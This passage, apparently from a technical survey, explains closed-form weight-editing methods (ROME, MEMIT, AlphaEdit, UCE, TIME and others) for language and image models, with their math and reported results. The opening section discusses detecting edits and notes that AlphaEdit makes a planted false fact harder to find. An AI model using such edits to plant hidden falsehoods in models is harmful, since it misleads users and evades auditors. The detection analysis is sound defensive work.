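The same operation can show that someone has edited a model. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted the different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia passages. The average was 1.37 for an unedited GPT-J and 2.46 for an edited one. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84, so the method would need many passages to detect an edit reliably.

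They also trained part of each model to name the planted answer from the edited matrix alone. This worked for 99% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. But the training set was 600 edited versions of the original matrix, and anyone who has the original can find an edit by subtracting it from the edited matrix. Deleting the largest pieces is more useful in practice because it needs neither the original weights nor any training.

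MEMIT's edits were harder to undo. Attempts to reverse them recovered the original token in at most 55% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 75% for Mistral, another model of about the same size. Edits made with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines the weight change to directions the preserved facts hardly use, were harder still to find. The trained models produced the planted answer less than 3% of the time. In Llama 3, recovering 64% of the original tokens required deleting 2,162 pieces, more than half of each edited matrix. A false fact would therefore be easier to hide with AlphaEdit than with ROME.

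## Replacing and removing concepts in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model fills in details that a prompt leaves out. For "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion draws red roses, and for "a photo of a CEO" it draws a woman only 4% of the time. Someone may want to change these defaults, or to stop a model from imitating a living artist or drawing nudity. Several methods make such changes with much the same least-squares algebra as the 2020 method.

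Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps until a picture remains. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder.

### Where the text enters the picture

The text vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies every text vector $c_i$ by two matrices, which gives an attention key $W_Kc_i$ and an attention value $W_Vc_i$. Each location $p$ in the unfinished picture supplies a query $q_p$, a vector of $m$ numbers. The layer's output there is a weighted average of the attention values:

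$$o_p = \sum_i a_{pi}\,W_Vc_i, \qquad a_{pi} = \frac{\exp(q_p^TW_Kc_i/\sqrt m)}{\sum_j \exp(q_p^TW_Kc_j/\sqrt m)}.$$

If the query at an image location closely matches the attention key for "roses", that word gets most of the attention weight there. $W_K$ therefore affects where in the image a word has an effect, and $W_V$ affects what the word adds there.

Each cross-attention layer contains two associative memories, $W_K$ and $W_V$, that share the same keys. The text vector $c_i$ is the key, and $W_Kc_i$ and $W_Vc_i$ are the values. In attention's own terminology, however, $W_Kc_i$ is called a key and only $W_Vc_i$ is called a value.

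Both memories suit a closed-form edit. Each is a plain matrix multiplication, so the least-squares formula applies directly. The text vectors are the same at every step and location, regardless of how the image looks so far. The editor can get the new value by running a different prompt through the same matrix, without a search like ROME's.

### TIME: making roses blue

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a method that edits these matrices. The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that adds the wanted detail, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token in the source with the same token in the destination and ignores the vector for "blue". The colour still has an effect because the text encoder has already mixed it into the vector for "roses".

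Write $c_i$ for the source vectors and $c_i^*$ for their partners. For $W_K$ and $W_V$ in turn, TIME finds the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W' = \Bigl(\lambda W + \sum_i Wc_i^*c_i^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^T\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors for "a", "pack" and "of" are identical in the two prompts. The targets in their terms are therefore the matrix's old outputs, and only the term for "roses" has a new target.

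For a single text vector $c$, the weight change is

$$\Delta = \frac{W(c^*-c)\,c^T}{\lambda + c^Tc}.$$

The edit's direction is $c$, whereas the 2020 method would use $C^{-1}c$. It is a softened version of the crude edit in the three-key memory, which ignored how the keys overlap. The outputs for another text vector $k$ change in proportion to $c^Tk$, so a component that many prompts share contributes fully to the change.

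TIME edits all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 0.4 seconds, changing 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 104 edits, each with five related prompts whose images should change and five whose images should not. For example, after an edit that makes dogs green, "a puppy" should produce a green puppy and "a cat" an ordinary cat. They used CLIP to measure which description each image matched better.

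The edited prompt gave the desired result 88.1% of the time, up from 10.5% before the edit, and related prompts did so 69.0% of the time, up from 12.3%. But the share of unrelated prompts that gave their usual result fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. TIME can only make a prompt produce things that the model already draws, and the researchers had dropped another 43 edits because the unedited model couldn't reliably draw the target even when the prompt asked for it.

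Raising $\lambda$ is a poor way to protect other prompts. For a single text vector, it shrinks the weight update without changing its direction. In a trial with eight edits, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 cut success on related prompts from 67.8% to 49.3%, while the score for unrelated prompts rose only from 65.4% to 66.5%.

Orgad and colleagues also used $\lambda$ to adjust how often images of each of 35 professions showed a man or a woman. They edited "a CEO" toward "a female CEO" and searched for the $\lambda$ that gave equal numbers of men and women. The best values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to a million for clerks. On new prompts, the share of women among CEOs rose from 4% to 35%, but for teachers it fell from 85% to 35%, overshooting the target. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender, the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28.

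When the researchers edited all the professions at once, the imbalance fell only to 0.48, because editing one profession also changed others. For instance, showing more software developers as women also led the model to show more CEOs as women. In a separate test that combined 82 edits of other kinds, only 47% of the pictures for unrelated prompts kept their usual appearance.

### UCE: a list of things to protect

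Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general penalty with a list of concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, and minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2.$$

The solution has the same form as MEMIT's, with the protected list in place of the sample of old keys:

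$$W' - W = \sum_{i\in E} W(c_i^*-c_i)\,c_i^T\,\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^T\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

TIME is the special case in which the list contains no real concepts, only one vector of length $\sqrt\lambda$ along each coordinate axis. The sum of $c_jc_j^T$ over these vectors is $\lambda I$, which gives TIME's penalty. A random sample of text vectors would give the second-moment matrix $C$ of the 2020 method. UCE lets the editor choose the entries, but in practice it also includes the coordinate-axis vectors, because a short list alone would give a matrix with no inverse.

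Using $C$ protects a concept in proportion to how common it is. An editor who uses a list instead can protect a little-known painter as strongly as a cat, but has to think to include the painter.

To erase an artist's style, UCE maps the last token of the artist's name to the vector for a neutral word such as "art". Suppose that text vectors have two numbers, with $(1,1)$ for Van Gogh, $(1,0)$ for "art" and $(2,-1)$ for Monet, and that the matrix is the single row $W=(2,3)$. Van Gogh's output is 5, and the edit should lower it to 2, the output for "art". With $\lambda = 1$, TIME changes the weights to $(1,2)$. UCE, with Monet on its list and no other penalty, changes them to $(1,1)$:

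| Text vector | Before | TIME | UCE, protecting Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh $(1,1)$ | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Monet $(2,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "art" $(1,0)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

UCE meets both of its conditions exactly. But the output for "art" also falls, even though "art" supplied the target, because it wasn't on the list. Adding "art" to the list produces a compromise, with outputs of about 2.3, 1.3 and 1.2, because two weights can't satisfy all three conditions exactly. The text vectors in the early versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 numbers, so UCE can satisfy many more conditions there, though not an unlimited number.

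### How many concepts UCE can erase

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put the rest on the protected list. They then generated pictures from ordinary captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption, with higher scores better. LPIPS here compares each picture with the one the unedited model drew from the same noise:

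| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 31.3 | |
| 1 | 14.4 | 31.4 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 31.5 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 30.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.5 | 16.8 | 0.47 |

Erasing up to 100 names changed the pictures but left them about as good. By 500, the model was badly damaged. A plausible reason is that the two lists together contain more names than a text vector has numbers. When nearly all the names keep their old outputs, a small change to the matrix is enough. When half must give the output for "art" and the other half must keep their old outputs, no matrix can do both exactly, and the best compromise may be far from the old weights. The captions aren't on either list, so little prevents their outputs from changing too.

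Protecting a long list of artists also protects artists who aren't on it. Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists, varied how many others they protected, and looked at 100 artists on neither list. With at least 500 names protected, the styles of those 100 hardly changed. A list that long works as a random sample of artists' names, so UCE comes close to the 2020 method with $C$ estimated from artists' names instead of general text.

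For objects, they erased ten classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns, without a list of protected concepts. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of its pictures on average, down from 78.2%, and recognised the other nine classes slightly more often than before. With ESD-u, a fine-tuning method, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of its pictures, and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%. These results are strong evidence that the edit works, but the test of side effects was easy because a golf ball has little in common with a French horn. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, warn that an erased concept may remain recoverable.

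### Changing proportions

UCE can also adjust how often an attribute appears. To balance the gender of doctors, the target is the output for "doctor" plus adjustable amounts of the outputs for "male" and "female":

$$v^* = W(c_{\text{doctor}} + \alpha_1 c_{\text{male}} + \alpha_2 c_{\text{female}}).$$

The program generates sample pictures, uses CLIP to count the men and women in them, adjusts the amounts and edits again. Once the pictures for a profession are within five percentage points of the desired share, it moves that profession to the protected list so that later edits disturb it less.

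This addresses the problem TIME had with many professions. Averaged over the professions, the imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME and 0.31 for TIME with a protected list. (The unedited model scored 0.57 in TIME's own test, which used different prompts.) But some professions that started nearly even got worse. The imbalance for counsellors rose from 0.06 to 0.40, although a gap as small as 0.06 should have put them on the protected list almost immediately. The list protects the output for one text vector, and "counselor" may have a somewhat different vector in another sentence.

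Balancing the professions does not correct the bias of other words, such as "successful", which can bring the imbalance back when they appear in a prompt. The unedited model drew "a person" as a man half the time, but "a successful person" as a man 88% of the time.

Gandikota and colleagues also combined the artist, profession and nudity edits in one model. Its gender imbalance was 0.27, slightly worse than with the profession edits alone. A detector found nudity in 58% fewer pictures, compared with 49% fewer when they edited only for nudity.

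### Editing the text encoder instead

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) applied ROME's rank-one formula to one layer of CLIP's text encoder instead of editing cross-attention. They estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text and searched for a new value that would make the encoder's summary of "the Prince of Wales" resemble its summary of "Prince William" and differ from its summaries of "Prince Charles" and unrelated texts.

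On TIME's own data set, ReFACT succeeded on 88.0% of related prompts, against 64.1% for TIME, and did not affect 79.2% of unrelated ones, against 76.0%. On 100 new edits, mostly to people's roles and the appearance of objects, ReFACT scored 86.8% on related prompts and 95.4% on unrelated ones. TIME did much worse on these edits, but Arad and colleagues had to adapt it for them because it needs two prompts that share words. When they made 90 edits in a row with ReFACT, each worked almost as well as it did alone.

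ReFACT's improvement over TIME can't be credited to $C^{-1}$ alone, because ReFACT also edits a different part of the model and searches for its target. It preserved faces less well than TIME, and an edit to one feature could turn the person into someone else.

### Larger models and sparse matrices

Closed-form edits became less effective as models grew. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has 340 million weights in its key and value projections, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *EMPTY SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) found that UCE barely erased artistic styles from SDXL. They suggest that UCE's solution spreads tiny changes over too many weights.

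Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight:

$$\min_{W'}\; \mathcal L_{\text{UCE}}(W') + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W'_{ij}|.$$

This has no one-step solution, so the program repeatedly takes a gradient step on UCE's objective and then moves every weight a fixed distance toward zero, without going past it. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes. The penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to how much they change, so 80% to 90% of the entries in the final matrices are zero. The matrices take about 70% less space to store, but the method gives up the 2020 aim of changing as little as possible.

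The damage shows in the results. Before editing, CLIP recognised the intended style in all of SDXL's Van Gogh and Picasso pictures and 98% of its Warhols. The table shows the figures after an edit meant to erase only Van Gogh:

| Method | Van Gogh | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 86% | 98% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation (fine-tuning) | 76% | 82% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 58% | 74% |

SPACE erased more of Van Gogh than UCE did, but it erased even more of Picasso. Novello and Tonello say that SPACE gives the best balance between erasing and preserving. That is hard to accept for this edit, since fine-tuning erased nearly as much with less damage, though it took 17 minutes. The side effects also vary. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso stayed at 92%.

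The same procedure without the sparsity penalty didn't erase Van Gogh's style, so the penalty matters. Making the matrices equally sparse without trying to erase anything would show how much of the lost style is just damage from deleting weights.

The case for SPACE is stronger for erasing nudity. On 142 prompts that tend to produce it, SDXL generated 61 images with nudity before editing, 37 after UCE and 16 after SPACE. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Novello and Tonello gave SPACE a more specific phrase to erase. They report that UCE did worse with that phrase.

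### Models that update the text as they draw

Newer image models differ in how they use text. Infinity, which builds a picture by predicting it piece by piece at increasing resolution, computes its text vectors once and uses them in every layer, as the older versions of Stable Diffusion do. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux process text and picture together, and each layer changes the text vectors. The memory's keys in the later layers then depend on the picture and the step, so a fixed list of text vectors can't describe them. Closed-form editors rely on such a list, so in theory they suit Infinity better.

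Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested two such editors, UCE and LocoEdit, on these models. LocoEdit uses TIME's formula but edits only the layers that matter most for a concept. They compared both with their own method, BLOCK, which trains a replacement for the layer that passes text into the image network. The replacement separates the text into features, and BLOCK redirects a concept's features to the output for an empty prompt.

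Their main score is the share of pictures in which a classifier did not find the erased concept. This can be misleading, because a model may fail to draw a style even before the edit. The "unedited" column, calculated from the classifier's accuracy on the original models, shows how often that happened:

| Model | Erased concept | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Style | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
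| Flux | Style | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Infinity-2B | Style | 61.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity-8B | Style | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Object | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Flux | Object | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Infinity-2B | Object | 4.4% | 85.7% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Infinity-8B | Object | 3.6% | 88.7% | 75.4% | 90.2% |

On Flux, the two closed-form editors apparently removed no styles. LocoEdit worked far better on Infinity than on the other two models, as expected, but UCE removed objects better from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it beat BLOCK by 16 points. UCE also did less harm to those two models. After it erased one object, the classifier recognised the others about 82% of the time in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux but only 69% in Infinity, compared with 94% to 96% before editing. Whether the text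 vectors stay fixed is therefore a poor predictor of how well UCE will work.

BLOCK usually preserved other concepts better but takes longer to set up. Training the replacement layer for Stable Diffusion 3.5 took about 100 minutes, while UCE needed five seconds of preparation. After that, each method erased a concept in under a second.

Kumar and colleagues also erased up to ten concepts, together or one after another. Both closed-form editors did much worse when erasing them one after another, because each edit started from weights that the earlier ones had changed. Anyone who keeps the original weights can avoid this by solving again for all the concepts whenever a new one is added.

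## What the covariance protects, and what it does not

The least-squares formula guarantees the smallest total disturbance only for a single change to one set of weights, not for a hundred changes in a row or for a later input whose key differs slightly from the edited one. Most tests of these two weaknesses use language models.

### Exact and approximate storage

In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues treat ROME and MEMIT as the hard-constraint and soft-constraint versions of one problem, which they call the preservation-memorisation objective. The Lagrange-multiplier argument behind ROME also works for a batch of facts.

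With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their residuals as the columns of $R$, the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,\bigl(K_1^TC^{-1}K_1\bigr)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}.$$

Gupta and colleagues call this method EMMET. With a single fact, the matrix in brackets is the key's leverage, and the formula reduces to ROME's.

With several facts, the matrix in brackets contains the overlaps between the whitened new keys. If two keys are nearly identical but must map to different values, storing both exactly requires a large change to the weights. For example, raising the output for $(1,0.1)$ by 1 while keeping the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged means adding $(0,10)$ to the weights, which moves the output for $(0,1)$ by 10. Inverting the matrix was also numerically unstable in practice, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each diagonal entry.

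That repair quietly turns the hard constraint into a soft one. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$R\,K_1^T\bigl(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T\bigr)^{-1} = R\,\bigl(\lambda I + K_1^TC^{-1}K_1\bigr)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}.$$

The left side is MEMIT's weight change and the right side is EMMET's with $\lambda$ added to the diagonal. Stabilised EMMET is therefore MEMIT with $\lambda = 0.1$, if both methods scale $C$ the same way. This makes it less surprising that the two methods performed similarly on batches of up to 10,000 facts.

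The choice of constraint makes little difference when editing single facts. Gupta and colleagues limited ROME and MEMIT to one layer and made 1,000 separate edits to each of three models. ROME scored 89.6 overall and MEMIT 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, and both scored 92.3 on GPT-J. On Llama 2, ROME scored 91.7 and MEMIT 90.9, and MEMIT was five points lower on reworded prompts.

### Forgetting, then collapse

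Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to edit four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one statement at a time. At first nearly every new edit succeeded. But the neighbourhood score kept falling, and the models slowly forgot earlier edits, even though no subject appeared twice. They also gradually got worse at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

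Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the set, the model simultaneously lost almost all the earlier edits, became unable to do the tasks, and began failing to store new facts.

A single edit triggered each collapse. When the researchers made one of these "disabling edits" in an untouched model, that model collapsed too. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues considered this a fundamental limitation of ROME. However, the later experiments in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* used a revised version, r-ROME, which does not make models collapse. Since r-ROME solves the same constrained problem, the original implementation probably caused the collapses.

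GPT-J lasted longer under MEMIT than under ROME, collapsing after about 1,400 edits made one at a time. ROME also made it forget almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did. The last edit before the MEMIT collapse did no such harm when the researchers made it first, so no single edit caused the collapse. However, MEMIT's edits failed more often than ROME's, and GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

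The interference formula accounts for the gradual part. Each edit $j$ moves the output for every other key $k$ by some fraction of its residual $r_j$, and after $n$ edits these movements add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\,\frac{k_j^TC^{-1}k}{k_j^TC^{-1}k_j}.$$

Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so one edit to a key of average leverage moves a typical output by about $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or 1.25%, of the intended change. If the movements from different edits are unrelated, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, to about 12% after 100 edits and 40% after 1,000. The total grows faster if the movements tend to point the same way.

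The procedure does not correct this drift. ROME computes $C$ from the original model's keys, so it protects an earlier edit no more than any other input with a similar key. It also measures the disturbance from each new edit relative to the current weights, so the errors left by earlier edits are among the outputs it tries to preserve.

The three-key memory from the derivation shows the effect. The first edit raised the output for $(1,0)$ from 1 to 3 and lowered the output for $(0,1)$ from 0 to −1. A second edit that restores the output for $(0,1)$ to 0 changes the weights from $(3,-1)$ to $(2.5,0)$, so the first key now returns 2.5. Solving for both facts together gives the weights $(3,0)$, which store both exactly.

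A sum that grows this smoothly doesn't explain a sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layer eventually differs so much from the original that the other layers can't use its output. A damaged model may also need a larger residual to produce the same answer, which would damage it further.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) proposes that a model's general abilities depend on the largest singular directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits distort. In a test on Llama 3 with 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits, performance held up at first and fell rapidly after round 10. One measure of distortion dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the collapse was well under way. The distortion and the collapse clearly occur together, but this order makes it harder to say that the distortion came first.

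### Breaking a ring of facts

The side effects of an edit are hard to study in real language models because nobody knows exactly which other facts the edit should change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) therefore uses a small invented world in which every fact is known.

It has 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings, each containing all the entities in a separate random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link each entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. Nishi and colleagues took random walks through these relations, wrote them out as strings of entities and relations, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next token. The model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It did almost as well on facts it had to infer, such as a relation it had seen only in reverse. When the researchers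 plotted its internal vectors in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring.

They then used ROME to change single facts. The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one on the ring. The table shows the average effect on recall for a ring whose facts the edit was supposed to leave alone, and the distortion of the vectors for that ring:

| Distance of edit | Change in recall (points) | Distortion |
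|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Even edits that corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly cost about 22 points of recall on average.

Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". They measure it by computing the distances between all pairs of entity vectors, before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$), and taking

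$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert}.$$

Across the edited models, this number accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. But it is a crude measure of shape, because doubling every distance would give a score of 1 even though the ring would remain intact.

The edits contradict other facts in the edited ring, so some of those facts have to become wrong. But this doesn't explain the damage to the other two rings, which are independent of the edited one and were damaged just as much. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the total disturbance grows with the square of the residual, and moving an answer by one step probably needs only a small residual because neighbouring entities have similar vectors.

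The damage is far worse than any single ROME edit does to a large model, probably because a two-layer network has little capacity to store 2,048 entities and 24 relations. The test on Llama 3 was accordingly gentler. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as "eight months after January is August." As they moved the false answers from one month off to three, the ring formed by the months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

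### When whitening works against the edit

Whitening protects other keys by concentrating an edit on whatever is unusual about the edited key. It works less well if rewording a question changes the unusual part.

Suppose keys have two features, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the first feature varies much more than the second. The edited key is $(10,1)$. In a new sentence, the same subject produces $(10,0.5)$, while a different subject produces $(10,-1)$. The table shows how much of the edit each key receives when the direction is $C^{-1}k_*$, and when it is the plain key $k_*$, which amounts to replacing $C$ with the identity matrix:

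| Key | With $C$ | With the identity |
|---|---|---|
| $(10,1)$, edited | 100% | 100% |
| $(10,0.5)$, same subject reworded | 75% | 99.5% |
| $(10,-1)$, different subject | 0% | 98% |

The reworded key has a cosine above 0.99 with the edited key, yet it receives only three quarters of the edit. Dropping $C$ restores the missing quarter but also applies nearly the whole edit to the other subject.

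Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that this amplification does harm and that language models don't need the protection. They study one setting, in which an editor changes several facts about the same subject at once, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. These facts share a key, so the MEMIT-Merge method looks for one value that produces all the new answers. The edited models complete statements correctly but often fail when a user asks for the same fact in a question with instructions.

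To explain this, Liu and colleagues compare two lengths. The first is the tolerance, which is how much random noise they can add to the new value before the model stops answering reliably. The second is the shift in the weight change's output when a differently worded prompt replaces the edited key $k$ with a slightly different key $\tilde k$, or $\lVert\Delta(\tilde k - k)\rVert$. They expect an edit to fail when the shift exceeds the tolerance:

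| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Shift, using $C$ | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Shift, using the identity | 17.4 | 2.2 |

Storing several facts in one value reduces the tolerance by a factor of four to six. Replacing $C$ with the identity then brings the shift back below the tolerance on Qwen2.5, but the shift stays above it on Llama 3.1. On both models, the loss of tolerance is a much larger effect than the covariance trap. Single edits had seemed to cope with rewording because their tolerance is so wide that the model tends to give the new answer whenever the subject comes up.

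The two lengths are less comparable than they look. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly misses the few directions that affect the answer, but a change of wording may not. The two formulas may also produce different amounts of change at the edited key, and an edit that produces less change there will cause a smaller shift. Dividing each shift by the change at the edited key would correct this second problem.

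The mathematical argument in Liu and colleagues' appendix doesn't establish the trap, because it assumes that the mismatch $\tilde k - k$ is orthogonal to the edited key after whitening. Under that assumption, the weight change would have no effect on the mismatch and the shift would be zero. The trap requires the mismatch and the edited key to overlap, as they do in the example above, so the evidence for it comes from the measurements.

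Their proposed method, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity and searches for the new value using eight phrasings of each fact instead of one. On Qwen2.5, this raised the share of correct answers to instruction-style questions from 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge to 86.7%, and from 52.8% to 63.8% on reworded versions of the questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts was almost the same, at 63.3% against 63.8%. Undoing either change made the results worse, so the identity does contribute.

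Liu and colleagues conclude that $C$ is redundant because the keys of different subjects are already nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.04 on Qwen2.5 and 0.11 on Llama 3.1. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' finding that keys in Llama 3.1 become nearly orthogonal only after whitening. Near-orthogonality also doesn't hold for similar names such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", whose keys had a cosine of about 0.5. An edit that credited Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16 also changed the model's answer about the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which uses $C$.

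The tests of side effects involve only a few edits at a time, but small overlaps cause most of their damage when they accumulate over many edits. In a trial of successive edits on Llama 3.1, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3 after 20 edits to 59.2 after 40. TIME, which edits text-to-image models along the plain key, made results on unrelated prompts much worse after a single edit. The evidence therefore supports dropping $C$ for small batches of facts about one subject, but does little to show whether it can be dropped for thousands of edits.

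But mismatched keys also occur outside this setting. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that facts edited into a model as questions failed to appear in ordinary sentences about 70% of the time. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL answered that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. One way to reduce this mismatch without giving up $C$ would be to use several phrasings to choose the key, much as the 2020 method uses several marked horses.

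### Using only the empty directions

Another group of methods gives stronger protection than $C$ does. If the stored keys have no component along some direction, a weight change confined to that direction doesn't alter the outputs for those keys, however large the change is. Such directions form the null space of the stored keys.

Suppose every stored key is a multiple of $(1,0)$, and we want to raise the output for a new key, $(0.6,0.8)$, by 2. Adding $(0,2.5)$ to the weights does this, since $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$, and leaves the output for every stored key unchanged. But if the sample missed a key such as $(2,0.1)$, the output for that key rises by 0.25. No change of this kind can edit the output for $(1,0)$, because that key lies entirely in the protected direction.

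Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to language models. They find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$, where $K_0$ contains 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, and keep only those with eigenvalues below 0.01, since real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^T$ removes everything outside the nearly empty directions. The method then minimises

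$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2,$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the weight change small, and the third protects the earlier edits, which ROME's $C$ leaves out. In terms of eigenvalues, $C^{-1}$ divides each component of a key by $\lambda_j$, whereas $P$ deletes the component if $\lambda_j$ is above the threshold and otherwise leaves it alone.

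Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model in succession, in batches of 100:

| Method | Llama 3: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | GPT-J: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% | 16.22% | 18.56% | 83.11% |
| ROME | 64.40% | 61.42% | 49.44% | 57.50% | 54.20% | 52.05% |
| MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% | 98.55% | 95.50% | 63.64% |
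| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% | 99.75% | 96.38% | 75.48% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of these on Llama 3. On GPT-J, MEMIT stores the new facts almost as well, and AlphaEdit's advantage is mainly in preserving neighbouring facts. But AlphaEdit still disturbs neighbouring facts on Llama 3, where its neighbourhood score is 22 points below the unedited model's. Its advantage nearly disappears when there are few edits. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) made 50 edits about the uses of household objects to a small Llama model. AlphaEdit scored 0.87 for leaving other objects unaffected, and MEMIT scored 0.86.

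AlphaEdit's theoretical guarantee fails because the null space is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the outputs for preserved knowledge moved further and further, often more than under MEMIT. This is surprising because AlphaEdit has better neighbourhood scores than MEMIT on the same model and data set. If both results are right, the projection may not be the main reason for AlphaEdit's success, and the penalty on the size of the weight change is an obvious alternative.

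Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments and got nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. But their score for whether generated text agrees with the new fact was 3.4 on Llama 3 instead of the published 32.4, and they couldn't find the reason. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long runs of edits also made models worse at general tasks and changed how they refused unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models.

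AlphaEdit therefore postpones the collapse by several thousand edits. It also still has the problem of mismatched keys, because it puts the whole edit into directions that ordinary text hardly uses. In Liu and colleagues' tests on several facts per subject, Llama 3.1 answered 34.3% of the instruction-style questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 22.4% before editing and 87.3% after editing with RoSE.

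### Keeping edits outside the network

An editor can leave a network's weights unchanged and store new facts in a separate memory. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1972 construction for this memory, a plain sum of value-times-key matrices with no $C^{-1}$. It also keeps a register of each fact's key, value and weight. To delete a fact, the program looks it up in the register and subtracts its matrix, which leaves exactly the memory that would exist had the fact never been stored.

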